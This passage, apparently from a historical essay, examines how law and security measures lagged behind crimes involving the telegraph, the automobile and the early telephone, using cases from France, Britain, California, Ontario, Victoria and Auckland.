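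This is a real problem for lags measured from an invention. Lags measured from the first recorded criminal use avoid much of it, because a fraud or theft has a date whatever people call the machine. Somebody still has to decide which crimes belong to which technology, and a different decision could change the result. Jones herself accepts that studying the technology first and the law second still works, and that it can reveal cause and effect that her own approach would tend to miss.

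### The disputed points

The three views disagree on four points that historical evidence can help to settle.

| Disputed point | Law follows misuse | Old law suffices | No fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did old law cover the crime? | Only in part, and least well when the crime was new | Usually, once courts had explained how it applied | In some countries and not others |
| Did rules wait for crime? | Yes, almost always | Not always, because fear can prompt a statute early | It depended on local politics and existing law |
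| What reduced the crime? | Late security measures or a late statute | Mainly enforcement of general law, with little help from special statutes | Law and design together, in ways that are hard to separate |
| Do gaps now close faster? | No, they are widening | There was seldom a serious gap in the first place | There is no reason to expect one trend everywhere |

The best evidence of whether old law covered the crime is what happened to the first people prosecuted for it. Convictions under old offences would support Dickinson, while acquittals because no offence fitted would count against him. A short prosecution lag alone isn't enough, since the first conviction might have come under a new statute.

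Dates can settle whether rules waited for crime, provided that advance rules count separately from targeted law.

The cause of a fall in crime is harder to establish. If a crime fell soon after a company redesigned its product and years before a statute, the redesign is the more likely cause. If the redesign and the statute came in the same year, the dates alone don't show which one reduced the crime.

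Finding out whether gaps now close faster requires comparing lags across periods, including cases where the gap is still open. Five older technologies are too few to establish a trend, especially since the crimes, and often the country, differ from one to the next. They could still cast doubt on the claim that gaps are widening if the oldest cases had the longest lags.

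## Telegraph crime and whether existing law reached it

In the nineteenth century, "telegraph" meant two machines. The optical telegraph passed signals by sight along a chain of towers, and the electric telegraph, which replaced it, sent them along a wire. Criminals used both, and the best documented cases come from France, Britain and California.

### The Blanc brothers' signals

The French state ran the largest optical telegraph. *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field, 1994) describes relay stations 8 to 10 kilometres apart on hills, towers and church belfries. At each station, an operator with a telescope read the signal from the previous station and repeated it by turning three jointed arms on the roof. In daylight and good weather, a message of 35 signals could travel through 22 stations from Paris to Lille in about eighteen minutes.

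A trader who could get market news by telegraph had a great advantage. Field points out that the first user of such news can gain far more than society does once everybody has it.

Between 1834 and 1836, two Bordeaux businessmen, François and Joseph Blanc, used the state's telegraph to learn Paris bond prices before anyone else, according to the encyclopaedia article *Chappe telegraph*. Parisian Fields' *The Rise and Fall of the Visual Telegraph* (2017), a popular account, describes how the brothers bribed operators to put deliberate mistakes into messages to show which way the Paris market had moved that day. A telegraph employee named Guibout made some of these mistakes, and investigators found signals when they searched his house.

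The brothers stood trial at Tours in 1837 and went free. According to the blog Parisian Fields, this was because they had broken no existing law, as "laws generally lag behind new technology". *telegraph aerien 12 574* (2025), a post on the blog Perfect for Roquefort Cheese, reports that the investors were jailed for bribing operators and eventually acquitted.

These two accounts don't fit together well. Bribing a public official was already a crime under the French Penal Code of 1810, so prosecutors had an old law to use. The jury may have thought the bribery unproved, or the defence may have persuaded the court that sending a false signal wasn't the kind of official act the bribery law covered. Only the second explanation would mean there was a gap in the law, and an acquittal alone doesn't show which is correct.

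Later in 1837 the French parliament made it a crime to send signals without the government's permission, whether by telegraph or any other means. Offenders faced up to a year in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 francs. Such a general ban was probably meant to protect the state monopoly from entrepreneurs who had begun to build private lines. A legislature worried mainly about corrupt operators would more naturally have written a law about operators. Given the timing, legislators may also have had the Blancs in mind, and a prosecutor could perhaps have used the law against somebody who copied them.

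The French statute lag is therefore three years if the 1837 law counts as targeted law. If it addressed only rival networks, France had not yet responded to the misuse. The prosecution lag is unknown because the brothers' trial ended without a conviction.

### False news on the London market

The public could use Britain's electric telegraph from 1843, and stockbrokers were among the first to rely on it. The earliest British telegraph fraud in Kisby Dickinson's thesis, the main source on the British cases, took place on the stock market in November 1847. By April 1848, false telegrams had announced that France had declared war on Austria, that the Russian emperor was dead and that Rothschild's bank in Paris had failed. Prices moved sharply, and anyone who knew the news was false could profit.

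In July 1848 false news spread of a rebellion in Ireland. People took it for a political hoax until they learned that somebody had been trading heavily in public securities. The Stock Exchange's committee opened an inquiry, and some newspapers wanted officials to see every message sent from Holyhead and Liverpool.

When asked in the House of Commons whether the government would act, Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, replied that it was impossible to prevent such frauds, though the culprits would probably be caught. An Act of 1846 allowed the government to take possession of the telegraph lines in an emergency, and Grey used this power in 1848 to stop the Chartists, who were campaigning for the vote, from communicating between London and the provinces. He refused to use it against fraud because closing the telegraph would do the country too much harm.

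Parliament passed the 1846 Act a year before the first recorded fraud, so if rules of any kind count, the Act refutes the strong form of the claim that technologies are misused before they are regulated. But it did not help investors who lost money in 1848, because Parliament had written it for public emergencies and Grey would not use it for anything else.

Obtaining money by false pretences and conspiring to defraud people were already crimes, so a new criminal offence would probably not have helped much. The difficulty was finding the culprits, because nobody could easily tell who had sent a false message, or even whether it had come by wire. Some forgers wrote out a "foreign telegram" and had it delivered by hand.

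Courts could convict when investigators identified a suspect. In British India, opium speculators hired former telegraph employees to cut the line between Galle and Bombay, attach their own instrument and battery, and alter messages as they passed. A court found a wealthy speculator guilty of instigating the scheme, according to an 1861 newspaper report.

In Britain, the earliest charge that Kisby Dickinson describes dates from 1866. A telegraph company clerk who handled the government's foreign messages was accused of overcharging for some and charging for others that he never sent. He was charged with the old offence of obtaining money by false pretences. This was nineteen years after the first market fraud, but that is only a rough figure for the prosecution lag. The clerk may have been acquitted, and there may well have been an earlier conviction, since Kisby Dickinson was not searching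 for the first one.

### The Acts of 1863 and 1884

Telegraph clerks could also make money by leaking genuine messages. In Berlin in 1854, employees passed on the contents of bankers' orders before delivering them, and accomplices bought the securities first. The bankers noticed that prices had already risen whenever they came to buy.

Britain's Telegraph Act 1863 set a fine of up to £20 for any telegraph company employee who disclosed a message, or who delayed one deliberately or through neglect. The Post Office took over the telegraph companies under an Act of 1868, and Parliament applied the same rule to Post Office staff.

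The earliest British leak for which Kisby Dickinson cites a dated report is from 1883, when clerks in Manchester were accused of leaking racing results. On those dates, the statute lag for leaks is minus twenty years. That figure is unreliable, because a clerk who quietly sold a racing result in 1860 would have left no newspaper report, and members of Parliament could have read about the Berlin case, which an English newspaper had covered. Kisby Dickinson also thinks such laws were meant mainly to reassure customers that their messages were secret, and only secondarily to prevent fraud.

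The law took longer to reach forgery. In November 1883 the Post Office's solicitor gave an opinion on a business trading as Hermann Loog Limited, which was advertising with exact imitations of Post Office telegrams and their envelopes. No Post Office statute covered this, but the solicitor found a remedy in civil law, reasoning that the heading "Post Office Telegraphs" was the Postmaster General's property, so the High Court could order the business to stop using it.

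Parliament created a criminal offence the following year. Under the Post Office (Protection) Act 1884, anyone who forged a telegram, altered one without authority, or knowingly passed off something else as a telegram could go to prison for up to twelve months. Prosecutors did not have to prove intent to defraud.

Kisby Dickinson argues that this episode "might be better explained as a process of adaptation" than as a lag. That is right for the imitation telegrams, because lawyers found a remedy in existing law straight away and the new offence followed within about a year.

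It is less convincing for forged and false telegrams in general. Fraudsters had been using them since the 1840s. In the 1870s, telegrams that appeared to come from a bank in Constantinople ordered brokers in London and Paris to sell about £2 million of Turkish stock. Counting from 1847, Parliament took 37 years to pass an Act that made forging a telegram an offence. Even that Act might not have covered all of the 1848 hoaxes, because a genuine telegram that contained a lie was not obviously a forgery.

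The civil remedy was also designed for the Post Office. The solicitor called the people deceived by the imitations "incautious", and in his opinion they mattered mainly as evidence that the business intended to deceive. Elsewhere in the thesis, Kisby Dickinson accepts that legislation against crimes involving technology has often come late.

Throughout those 37 years, anyone who used a forged telegram to obtain money still risked prosecution for false pretences, though victims often lacked somebody willing to prosecute. Bookmakers, for example, took bets by telegram and relied on the time stamped on the form to show that a bet had been placed before the race. A dishonest clerk could hold back an accomplice's telegram until the result came in, add the winner's name and send it on with the earlier time. This was plainly fraud, but Post Office officials believed that the police would generally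 drop such a case if the bookmaker did not want to prosecute.

The Post Office could hinder police investigations. In 1900 it refused to give the Liverpool police information about a suspected fraudster, because its rules protected customers' secrecy. It had to hand the information over after the Home Office intervened, but the head constable complained that the delay had made it "valueless".

### Telegraph money orders

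The Post Office took fraud more seriously when its own money was at risk. From 2 September 1889, a customer could pay in money at one post office, which would then send another office a "telegram of advice" with instructions to pay the same sum to a named person. Because the second office relied on this telegram when paying out, a clerk could get cash by forging one.

Officials had expected this. In August 1888 the Treasury refused to approve a trial unless the risk of fraud was completely excluded. It agreed in March 1889, on condition that the fee was high enough to cover possible losses. In February 1890 the Post Office added a check, though it could reveal a forgery only after the money had been paid out. The issuing office also had to post a paper advice, and the paying office had to report any that failed to arrive.

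The first recorded fraud came on 9 November 1891, more than two years after the service began. Samuel Bryant, a telegraphist at the Central Telegraph Office in London, forged a form for an order from Canterbury to Borough High Street. He copied the issuing office and serial number from a genuine order he had handled six days earlier. He put the form among press messages, and an unsuspecting colleague sent it on. Bryant then destroyed the form and collected the money under a false name.

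The Borough High Street office never received the paper advice and failed to report it missing, and a clerk elsewhere also overlooked the problem. The Post Office's investigators heard about the fraud eight days late, but they still caught Bryant, who pleaded guilty to forgery at the Old Bailey in the session of 14 December. The prosecution lag was five weeks. The statute lag was minus seven years, because Parliament had made forging a telegram a crime before telegraph money orders existed.

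The law plainly did not deter everyone, and the Post Office tightened its own procedures after each fraud.

| Fraud | How it worked | What the Post Office did next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1891, London | Bryant forged a form at an office that relayed telegrams | Required a supervisor's signature at relaying offices, March 1892 |
| August 1892, Swansea | A clerk forged a form at the paying office and collected the money himself | Required a signature at paying offices as well, January 1893 |
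| October 1894, London | A group forged supervisors' signatures on three orders of £25 each | A committee proposed confirming orders of £10 or more with the issuing office, February 1895 |
| July and August 1895, Manchester | A group repeatedly cashed forged orders at several offices | Made that confirmation compulsory before payment, August 1895 |

The confirming telegram had been proposed before 1895. The director of the investigation branch, a Mr Phillips, asked for it in 1892, warning that it took "time for the possibilities of fraud to suggest themselves to the dishonest". The managers of the money order service replied that two small frauds did not justify the extra work.

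After the Post Office adopted the confirming telegram, nobody reported a successful fraud above £10 for five years. One clerk obtained money with forged orders in 1898, but they were for £7 and £8, below the limit for confirmation. Another clerk tried for £20 that December and failed because someone else was in the office when the message asking for confirmation arrived. These cases suggest that the confirming telegram itself was preventing larger frauds. If so, the control lag was a little under four years, from November 1891 to August 1895.

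There had been only four recorded frauds or groups of frauds by then, so a quiet five years could be partly luck. The return of fraud after the Post Office removed the check is better evidence that it worked. Managers complained that confirmation delayed payments, and forgeries by staff had cost the taxpayer only £163 between 1889 and 1902. The Post Office dropped the requirement in 1905. Recorded fraud rose again from 1907, and in May of that year one sub-postmaster obtained £367 in four days, though he returned it when he was found out.

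Some of this increase might have happened anyway. The Post Office had raised the maximum order to £40 in 1902, and a forger had already obtained a £35 order in January 1905 after staff let a stranger into an instrument room. But in 1925 the investigators still thought restoring the confirming telegram would prevent most of the frauds. They didn't expect the Postmaster General to agree, because confirmation was slow and the losses were small.

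Kisby Dickinson concludes from this history that it is too simple to say that crime outruns regulation, since the Post Office was trying to manage fraud, not eliminate it. Her strongest evidence is that the Post Office knew of a control that worked and gave it up for the sake of speed. Forging a telegram was a crime the whole time, so the criminal law can't explain why the frauds stopped or came back.

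### California's law of 1862

Workers completed the telegraph line across the United States in October 1861 (Horvitz & Levy, *The first transcontinental telegram*, 2019). California passed an Act for the Regulation of the Telegraph the next year, and LegIntent's *Penal Code Section 631* (2025) traces the state's modern wiretapping law to section 6 of that act. The historian Brian Hochman, interviewed in Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of Surveillance in America*, calls the 1862 act the earliest statute against wiretapping. He says the first person convicted was D. C. Williams, a stockbroker, in 1864.

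If Williams was also the first person in California to intercept telegrams, the statute came two years before the first interception and the prosecution less than a year after it. Reason's *In The Listeners, Brian Hochman Details History of Eavesdropping*, a review of Hochman's book, describes the state's legislators as "ahead of the game".

Accounts of the crime differ, however. In *Reason*'s version, Williams tapped a line and used the information for his own trades. In *Smithsonian Magazine*'s, he listened in on corporate lines and sold what he heard to stock traders. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Barnold Law's *Espionage* (2012), Williams used no wiretap. He took a room in a Placerville hotel where a telegraph company had its office and decoded incoming messages by ear. He was arrested after he tried to bribe the telegraph agent for exclusive news of a mining lawsuit and the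 agent turned him in.

The difference matters because someone who listens through a wall hasn't touched a wire. If the hotel story is correct, either the 1862 law covered any kind of eavesdropping or the court convicted Williams of something else, such as the attempted bribe.

It is also unclear why California passed the law. None of these accounts mentions an earlier interception in the state, and Hochman connects the statute only with the arrival of the Pacific line. That doesn't prove legislators foresaw the crime. California already had local telegraph lines in the 1850s, so people had had years to listen in, and the Berlin leaks had shown what a stolen message could be worth. LegIntent derives the section from a New York penal code, but New York did not enact its penal code until 1881, so California can't have copied the 1862 version from it.

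California is therefore a recorded case of a targeted law that came before the misuse, though a single newspaper report of an interception in 1861 would reverse the order. The law covered only stolen messages, not lies sent by telegraph, and Congress did not pass the federal wire fraud statute until 1952.

### Which lag to use for the telegraph

The statute lags run from minus twenty years to 37, depending on the country and the misuse.

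| Misuse | First recorded | Prosecution lag | Targeted law | Statute lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False signals, France | 1834 | Unknown; the Blancs were acquitted | 1837, if it counts | 3 years |
| False and forged telegrams, Britain | 1847 | Roughly 19 years, perhaps less | 1884 | 37 years |
| Leaks by telegraph clerks, Britain | 1883 | Unknown | 1863 | Minus 20 years |
| Forged telegraph money orders, Britain | 1891 | 5 weeks | 1884 | Minus 7 years |
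| Interception, California | 1864 | Under a year | 1862 | Minus 2 years |

The rule for choosing a country is to prefer the earliest documented misuse. The main case is therefore France if the optical and electric telegraphs count as the same technology, and Britain if they don't. The French figure is valid only if the 1837 law was a response to fraud, which is doubtful. Britain's figure of 37 years is based on more certain dates, although for most of that time the police had an offence they could charge but didn't know who had committed it.

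## The automobile and whether rules waited for crime

The automobile has two legal histories, one about driving and one about crime. Legislatures made driving rules, covering speed, frightened horses and collisions, before the petrol car existed. Laws against car crime, mainly the theft of cars and their use in robberies, came much later. Careless driving isn't misuse, so only the crime laws can be used to measure a statute lag. The driving rules still matter because they may count as advance rules.

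### Britain's driving rules

Parliament first regulated self-propelled road vehicles in 1861, when these were steam engines hauling farm and industrial loads. According to Clapton's *Keeping Order* (2004), the 1861 Act set a speed limit of 10 miles per hour, and an 1865 Act cut this to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. The 1865 Act also required at least three people to work each engine, one of them walking sixty yards ahead with a red flag. From 1878 councils could waive the flag requirement, but few did.

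The 1865 Act came about twenty years before the petrol car, so the stagecoach and railway industries can't have lobbied for it because they feared petrol cars. Kyprianou, a law student writing on an Open University blog, repeats the popular story that they lobbied out of fear of the car. Cars later came under the Act because courts held that a "locomotive" was any vehicle not propelled by a horse or a person's legs. On 28 January 1896 a constable on a bicycle chased Walter Arnold's Benz for five miles in Kent, as Pilastro (2024) recounts in *Bizarre story of the horseless carriage charged with first speeding offence*. Arnold had been driving at 8 miles per hour and received the first recorded speeding fine.

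Parliament therefore first responded to the car by relaxing the law. The Locomotives on Highways Act 1896 freed vehicles under three tons from the red flag and allowed them to travel at up to 14 miles per hour, a limit that officials then reduced to 12. The old rule had covered too much, which is one of the faults Bennett Moses finds in laws that predate the technology they govern.

The Motor Car Act 1903 required owners to register their cars and display a number, and drivers to hold a licence, which cost five shillings and involved no test, according to Grace's Guide's *1903 Motor Car Act*. It also raised the speed limit to 20 miles per hour and created an offence of reckless driving. Police had struggled to enforce the earlier limits, since a speeding charge often required two constables, an expensive watch and a stretch of road measured by an engineer. The older charge of "furious driving"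 suited horses better, because a constable could see a horse straining, whereas a car at the same speed looked effortless.

The 1861 Act came 35 years before the first reported car theft. According to a list in the NZ Herald, France had number plates in 1893, three years before that theft. These rules refute the strong form of the claim that misuse comes before regulation, unless only rules about crime count. That restriction would exclude speed limits and the red flag, but registration is harder to exclude because a record that identifies a speeding driver can also identify the owner of a stolen car.

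### Ontario acts early and Victoria waits

The Canadian province of Ontario passed its first Motor Vehicles Act in 1903, when it had about 250 cars. New York had required registration a year earlier. *A Danger and a Nuisance* (Los, 2014) quotes a Toronto newspaper that attributed the city's lack of accidents so far to luck and warned against relying on it. The legislature responded to a foreseeable danger two years before Toronto, the province's largest city, had its first motoring death in June 1905.

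The legislature made some concessions to motorists. It raised the bill's proposed speed limit in towns from 7 to 10 miles per hour after car and tyre makers complained, and it halved the maximum fine to $25. The new Toronto Automobile Club also objected to visible registration numbers, arguing that they would make cars too easy to identify after an accident, but the legislature kept them.

Later amendments were harsher. From 1905 an owner was responsible for any breach of the Act, whoever was driving. From 1906 drivers had to stop after an accident, and drunken driving was an offence. Courts recorded 395 convictions under the Act in 1908, only 22 of them against non-residents, although politicians had blamed American tourists for much of the trouble. Prince Edward Island banned all cars that year.

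Car theft seems to have entered Ontario's motoring law through a question about liability for accidents. In a case decided in 1913, the victim of a Toronto accident sued the man whose registration number was on the car. The man was certain that his own car had been in Hamilton that night. The court had to consider whether an owner must pay for an accident caused by a thief, but the man escaped liability on a technicality, and the question remained in dispute for years.

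The Australian state of Victoria had no special law for cars until 1909. Police used an 1890 Act against "furious" or "negligent" driving, which applied to any vehicle. In 1905 the government introduced a bill modelled on the British Act. James Boyd, a member for Melbourne, replied that recent convictions of motorists showed the existing law was sufficient. The bill failed before its third reading.

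Boyd made the argument Dickinson now makes for general law, and the convictions were real. The old law described the offence well enough, but it didn't help a constable on a bicycle identify the driver. "They simply smile at us as they rattle by," one constable said of motorists after a fatal accident in 1904. The chief commissioner added that drivers wore goggles, masks and similar coats, so his men couldn't tell who they were.

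Clapton attributes the bill's defeat partly to social class. Motorists were rich, and legislators were their friends or were motorists themselves. The state's chief justice was the first president of its automobile club. This fits Ogburn's explanation of cultural lag, in which a law comes late because the people who would have to pass it don't want it. Ontario's motorists were wealthy too, but rural voters outnumbered urban ones there and wanted cars restricted.

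### The first recorded thefts

Stealing a car counts as misusing it because the thief also uses it to get away. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Turley* (1957), which reviews the early history of American car theft, likewise describes the car as a valuable article that supplied its own means of escape.

The first car theft is usually said to be that of a Peugeot belonging to Baron de Zuylen, a founder of French motoring, in Paris in June 1896. The evidence consists of modern retellings, which agree that the thief was the baron's mechanic but on little else. Grace's Guide's *Baron de Zuylen* gives the date as 1 June. Lenta.ua's *On this day for the first time in history* gives 8 June and says the mechanic took the car from the baron's garage. Listverse's *Top 10 Fascinating Firsts in Motoring* (2008) says he took it from the manufacturer's works, where it was being repaired,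 and that he and the car were later found in nearby Asnières. Lenta.ua also reports versions in which the thief escaped.

The year is probably right, but without a newspaper report or court record from the time, it is only a reported date. The prosecution lag is unknown because nobody can say whether the police caught the mechanic or whether he went to court. If they did catch him, the ordinary French law of theft would have applied. Lenta.ua dates the first robbery using a car to Paris in 1901, and robbery was also a crime long before then.

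These accounts mention no French law aimed at car theft, so the lag between the first thefts and a statute can't be measured for France. It can be for the United States, where Los Angeles recorded its first car theft on 16 November 1904, according to Automotive History's *The history of auto theft in Los Angeles*. Thieves may well have stolen cars earlier in other American cities, in which case any lag counted from 1904 is too short.

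Joyriders took cars for fun or transport and then abandoned them. Private remedies appeared quickly, and by 1910 motorists could choose from at least eleven "anti joy ride" devices, including steering wheel locks and combination locks for the bonnet, according to *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025).

### State borders and the Dyer Act

Americans owned about 500,000 cars in 1910 and nearly 6.5 million in 1919. A congressional committee acknowledged in 1919 that car theft was a crime in every state, but it recommended a federal law because thieves were driving stolen cars across state lines to associates who sold them.

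Richman and Seo (2022), in *How Federalism Built the FBI*, explain why borders made it hard to catch car thieves. A city had little reason to pay its police to pursue a thief who had left its territory. If officers elsewhere caught him, prosecutors might need an extradition order and money to bring witnesses from another state. Insurance companies therefore did much of the work of tracking stolen cars. They posted reward notices within about 150 miles of a theft, as far as an early car was likely to travel on bad roads, and in 1912 a group of them set up a bureau to circulate a single list of stolen cars.

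Insurers proposed the federal law. In 1918 the bureau's manager, E. L. Rickards, and a St Louis insurance director, Michael Doyle, suggested making it a federal crime to take a stolen car across state lines. Doyle knew his congressman, Leonidas Dyer, who told the House that theft premiums on cars costing $500 to $900 had more than doubled in a year and that some owners of cheap cars could hardly buy cover. Congress passed the bill about a month after debating it, and the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act, or Dyer Act, became law on 29 October 1919, the date given in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motor Vehicle And Aircraft Theft*.

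The premiums are better evidence of growing theft than the surviving counts, which start too late to show a trend before the Act. Maryland reported 922 stolen cars in 1919, and owners got back 709, according to Automobile and American Life's *The 1919 Dyer Act and the Curbing of Automobile Theft* (2014). An insurance agent put thefts nationwide in 1921 at 60,145, about one car in every 175, and recoveries at 43,664.

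By 1919 nine states, including Maryland and Michigan, had also passed title laws, which required an official record of each car's owner so that buyers and police could check ownership. States without such laws became known as dumping grounds for stolen cars.

Existing law also had a gap within individual states. State larceny laws generally required proof that the thief meant to deprive the owner of the car permanently. They covered professional thieves from the start but missed many joyriders, who didn't mean to keep the car and could avoid a theft charge even when caught in the act. Some legislatures later created a separate offence of operating a car without the owner's consent, and Britain did much the same in the Road Traffic Act 1930.

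The statute lag was fifteen years, measured from the misuse in Los Angeles in 1904 to the Dyer Act. California was not among the nine states with title laws, though an earlier California law against joyriding would shorten the lag. Either way, the targeted law followed the misuse, as the weak form of the claim predicts. The prosecution lag was probably far shorter, because a thief who stayed in the state and kept the car faced an ordinary larceny charge.

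### What the Dyer Act did

Congress gave almost no thought to enforcement. Two months after the Act passed, an insurers' detective bureau had to ask the attorney general how an officer should make an arrest under it. Some insurers believed that federal marshals were responsible for enforcing it and complained that they were lax. Rickards did not meet the head of the Bureau of Investigation, the future FBI, until 1921, when they agreed on a division of work: insurers would collect reports of stolen cars, local police would find the cars, and the Bureau would connect the two across state lines.

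The cases then came quickly. An early newspaper article, *Dyer Anti-theft Law Brings About Numerous Arrests*, reported 2,773 arrests, 1,113 convictions and 2,120 recovered cars. The Act accounted for 44% of the Bureau's convictions in 1922 and 54% (2,123 of 3,950) in 1929. Richman and Seo argue that the Bureau welcomed these cases because they were easy to win and justified its budget.

Many of the people convicted did not belong to the gangs Dyer had described. Automobile and American Life's *From a National Insurance Crime Bureau Brochure, 1921* (2014) quotes a letter read in the House during a later attempt at repeal. It said that nearly 200 of the 450 federal boys at a training school in Washington had broken the Dyer Act, including two twelve-year-olds. According to Savitz's *Automobile Theft* (1959), a Senate report in the 1950s concluded that Congress had never meant the Act for joyriding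 juveniles.

The targeted law was also less clear than the old law it supplemented. It applied to cars the driver knew to be "stolen", and courts disagreed about whether this included cars obtained by trickery. In 1956 James Turley borrowed a friend's Ford in South Carolina to take some people home, drove it to Baltimore and sold it. Three federal appeal courts had read "stolen" narrowly enough to exclude cases like his, and three had read it broadly. In 1957, 38 years after Congress passed the law, the Supreme Court chose the broad reading, with three judges dissenting.

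It is hard to say whether the Act reduced theft. About 165,000 of America's 44.6 million cars disappeared in 1949, according to testimony quoted by Savitz. That is 3.7 per thousand, compared with 5.7 in 1921. But the two figures come from different insurance sources, and locks, registration and title laws had all spread in the meantime, so the Act can't account for the whole difference. The rate then doubled between 1950 and 1965.

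### Motor bandits

In Britain between the wars, newspapers worried more about criminals using cars than about car theft. The "motor bandit" drove to a robbery and escaped before the police could follow. The "smash-and-grab raider" broke a shop window, took the goods and drove off at speed. The press portrayed their female counterpart, the "bobbed-haired bandit", as both a fast driver and sexually promiscuous.

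An article in The Conversation treats motor bandits as folk devils, people onto whom the public projected a wider fear of modern life and fast machines. Its best evidence comes from a conference of chief constables, where participants noted that newspapers sensationalised stories about the bandits and sometimes invented them. Police forces were short of fast cars, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the threat, so their scepticism about the press deserves some weight.

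But the article gives no count of robberies involving cars, so it is impossible to say how far the alarm exceeded the crime. Some of the raids were real, though some of the stories were false. The supposed class of criminals who committed only this kind of crime was less clearly defined than the authorities and newspapers suggested.

Lurid newspaper stories about motor bandits can be an unreliable source for measuring lags. A historian who used them to date misuse could record a robbery that never happened, and so overestimate the lag. The legal gap was also small, because robbery and shopbreaking were crimes however the offender left the scene, and the car only made him harder to catch.

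### The immobiliser

American car theft kept rising after the war, and the first measures that clearly reduced it were mechanical. After Chevrolet removed an ignition position that let drivers leave the car unlocked, thefts of the 1965 models in one city were half those of the year before. A 1968 federal standard required better ignition locks on all new cars, and the theft rate fell by about a third from 1970 to the early 1980s. Thieves then learned to break open the steering column and force the lock with a large screwdriver, and the rate climbed to a new peak in 1991. This cycle resembles Ekblom's crime harvest and the arms race that follows it.

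The electronic immobiliser was harder to beat. It prevents the engine from starting unless it detects the right code in the key. General Motors introduced one in 1986 and over the next eight years fitted it to most of its models with high theft rates, including the Pontiac Firebird and Chevrolet Camaro, which had the highest rates of 1985.

Farrell tested the effect by comparing those models with similar American cars that did not receive anti-theft devices in the same years. The comparison cars for the Camaro and Firebird included sporty cars such as the Ford Mustang. Government regulators had drawn up the two groups for a 1998 report to Congress. Farrell combined these groups with official production and theft figures, which covered 141,385 thefts of new cars between 1983 and 1995.

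| Models | Thefts per 1,000 new cars, 1983–88 | Thefts per 1,000 new cars, 1992–95 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors models given immobilisers | 9.53 | 2.09 | Down 78% |
| Matched models without them | 4.46 | 4.30 | Down 4% |

The theft rate fell 77% relative to the matched models, which Farrell rounds to 80%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because although General Motors chose its most stolen cars, their theft rate had been high for six years in a row. The comparison would exaggerate the benefit if thieves who gave up on a Camaro took a Mustang instead. The matched group's rate did rise in 1991, but by the end of the period it was slightly lower than at the start.

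Farrell also claims that immobilisers caused the whole national decline in car theft, about 80% between 1990 and 2020, but the evidence for this is weaker. An earlier American study found that thefts fell by 49% between 1990 and 2007, while the number of cars without immobilisers fell by only 19%. Farrell replies that manufacturers protected the riskiest models first, so a few immobilisers could prevent many thefts. This is plausible because General Motors made 54% of the new cars stolen in 1985. But a Dutch study attributed only about 40% of the fall in the Netherlands to immobilisers, after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. Farrell considers that figure too low. Immobilisers probably caused a large part of the American decline, but a comparison of new cars up to 1995 can't show that they caused all of it.

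The Motor Vehicle Theft Law Enforcement Act of 1984 helped reduce car theft in a way Congress hadn't planned. It required manufacturers to stamp identifying numbers on fourteen parts of their high-theft models, to make stolen parts harder to sell, but this had little lasting effect. The Act also exempted a model if its maker installed an anti-theft device likely to work as well as stamping. Manufacturers fitted immobilisers to qualify, and these did reduce theft, although Congress hadn't required them.

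According to *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products*, a paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology, American car manufacturers spent the 1960s and 1970s blaming careless owners for thefts, and one critic accused them of profiting when victims bought replacements. Australia made immobilisers compulsory on new cars in July 2001. In 2000, Australian cars with an immobiliser that met the national standard had a theft rate 39% lower than cars with none, while cars with other immobilisers did no better than cars with none. These groups were not closely matched, so the comparison is weaker than Farrell's, but it suggests that a legal requirement has to specify a good device.

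Car theft in the Netherlands peaked in 1995, three years before a European directive made immobilisers compulsory, and Canadian car theft was falling before the national requirement of 2007. Farrell attributes this to manufacturers and cities that acted in advance. If so, a law can reduce crime before it takes effect, and anyone who looks only for a fall after the deadline would miss that earlier reduction.

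In the United States, the control lag was 87 years, from 1904 to the peak in 1991. The two earlier improvements don't count because thieves reversed them. Even the third has had setbacks. In the early 2020s, thefts of Hyundais and Kias rose sharply after thieves found a weakness in models sold there without immobilisers, and the manufacturers responded with a software update.

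## Telephone fraud and whether a statute ended it

The two main forms of telephone crime are lying to people over the phone for money and making calls without paying for them, at the expense of the telephone company and its customers. EBSCO's encyclopaedia article *Telephone fraud* similarly distinguishes telemarketing fraud from telephone service fraud. The two have had different histories because phone companies could redesign their equipment to stop people stealing calls, but nobody has yet found a design that stops callers from lying.

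### The first swindles

On Friday 21 September 1883 Robert Danks, a barrister's clerk in Birmingham, used a forged message to send his employer, Jesse Herbert, out of town. He then telephoned the office of Herbert's friend Alfred Young. Pretending to be Herbert, he told Young's clerk that he had left his cheque book at home and needed to borrow £5. The clerk agreed. Danks collected the money, about five times his weekly wage, and disappeared the next day. Kay and McGuire (2026), in *Direct connection*, report that a commentator at the time called this the first such fraud by telephone. The telephone had been in commercial use in Britain since 1878 and the first exchanges had opened in 1879, according to Kay (2014), in *Phone a friend?*

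The call was a small part of what Danks had done. According to the Auckland Star's *Perverted Talent*, reprinted from a British paper that November, he had already been to prison for forging cheques. Herbert had defended him, persuaded the judge to shorten his sentence and then given him a job. For about two years, Danks pocketed the money meant for Herbert's bills, and he wanted the £5 only to pay for his escape. The article describes him as still "urgently wanted", so the prosecution lag is unknown.

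Chairopoulou (2010) found in *Theft from a specified place* that the Old Bailey also heard its first case involving a telephone in 1883, an attempt to defraud a London stockbroker. But the telephone came up only because clerks testified that they used it to ask other firms for prices. That isn't misuse, so Danks remains the earliest case of misuse.

In December 1880, almost three years before Danks's call, a British court ruled that a telephone was legally a telegraph, which brought it within the Post Office's monopoly. Kay's thesis *Inventing telephone usage* (2014) shows that the Postmaster General used this power in 1884 to reprimand some Manchester clubs for reading out racing results to people who telephoned. The clubs had received the results by telegraph at a special rate and weren't allowed to pass them on. The 1880 ruling counts as an advance rule, but it protected the Post Office's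 income and did not protect Mr Young.

Prosecutors could charge telephone swindlers under the old law of false pretences, as they had with telegraph fraud, but proving who had made the call was harder. In Auckland in 1899, Edward Follas was accused of hiring a buggy by telephone under a false name and not paying the 15-shilling bill. The stable's owner said she recognised his voice. The magistrate refused to send him for trial on that evidence and dismissed the case, according to the newspaper report *By Telephone*. In 1901, a London forger was easier to link to his call because he had made it from the office of an undertaker who kept a record of every call.

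By 1921 the method was common enough in Auckland to have a name. A report headed *The "Telephone Trick"* describes how Ida Newman ordered boots and shoes from several shops in another woman's name. She pleaded guilty to the existing offence of obtaining goods by false pretences and received five years' probation.

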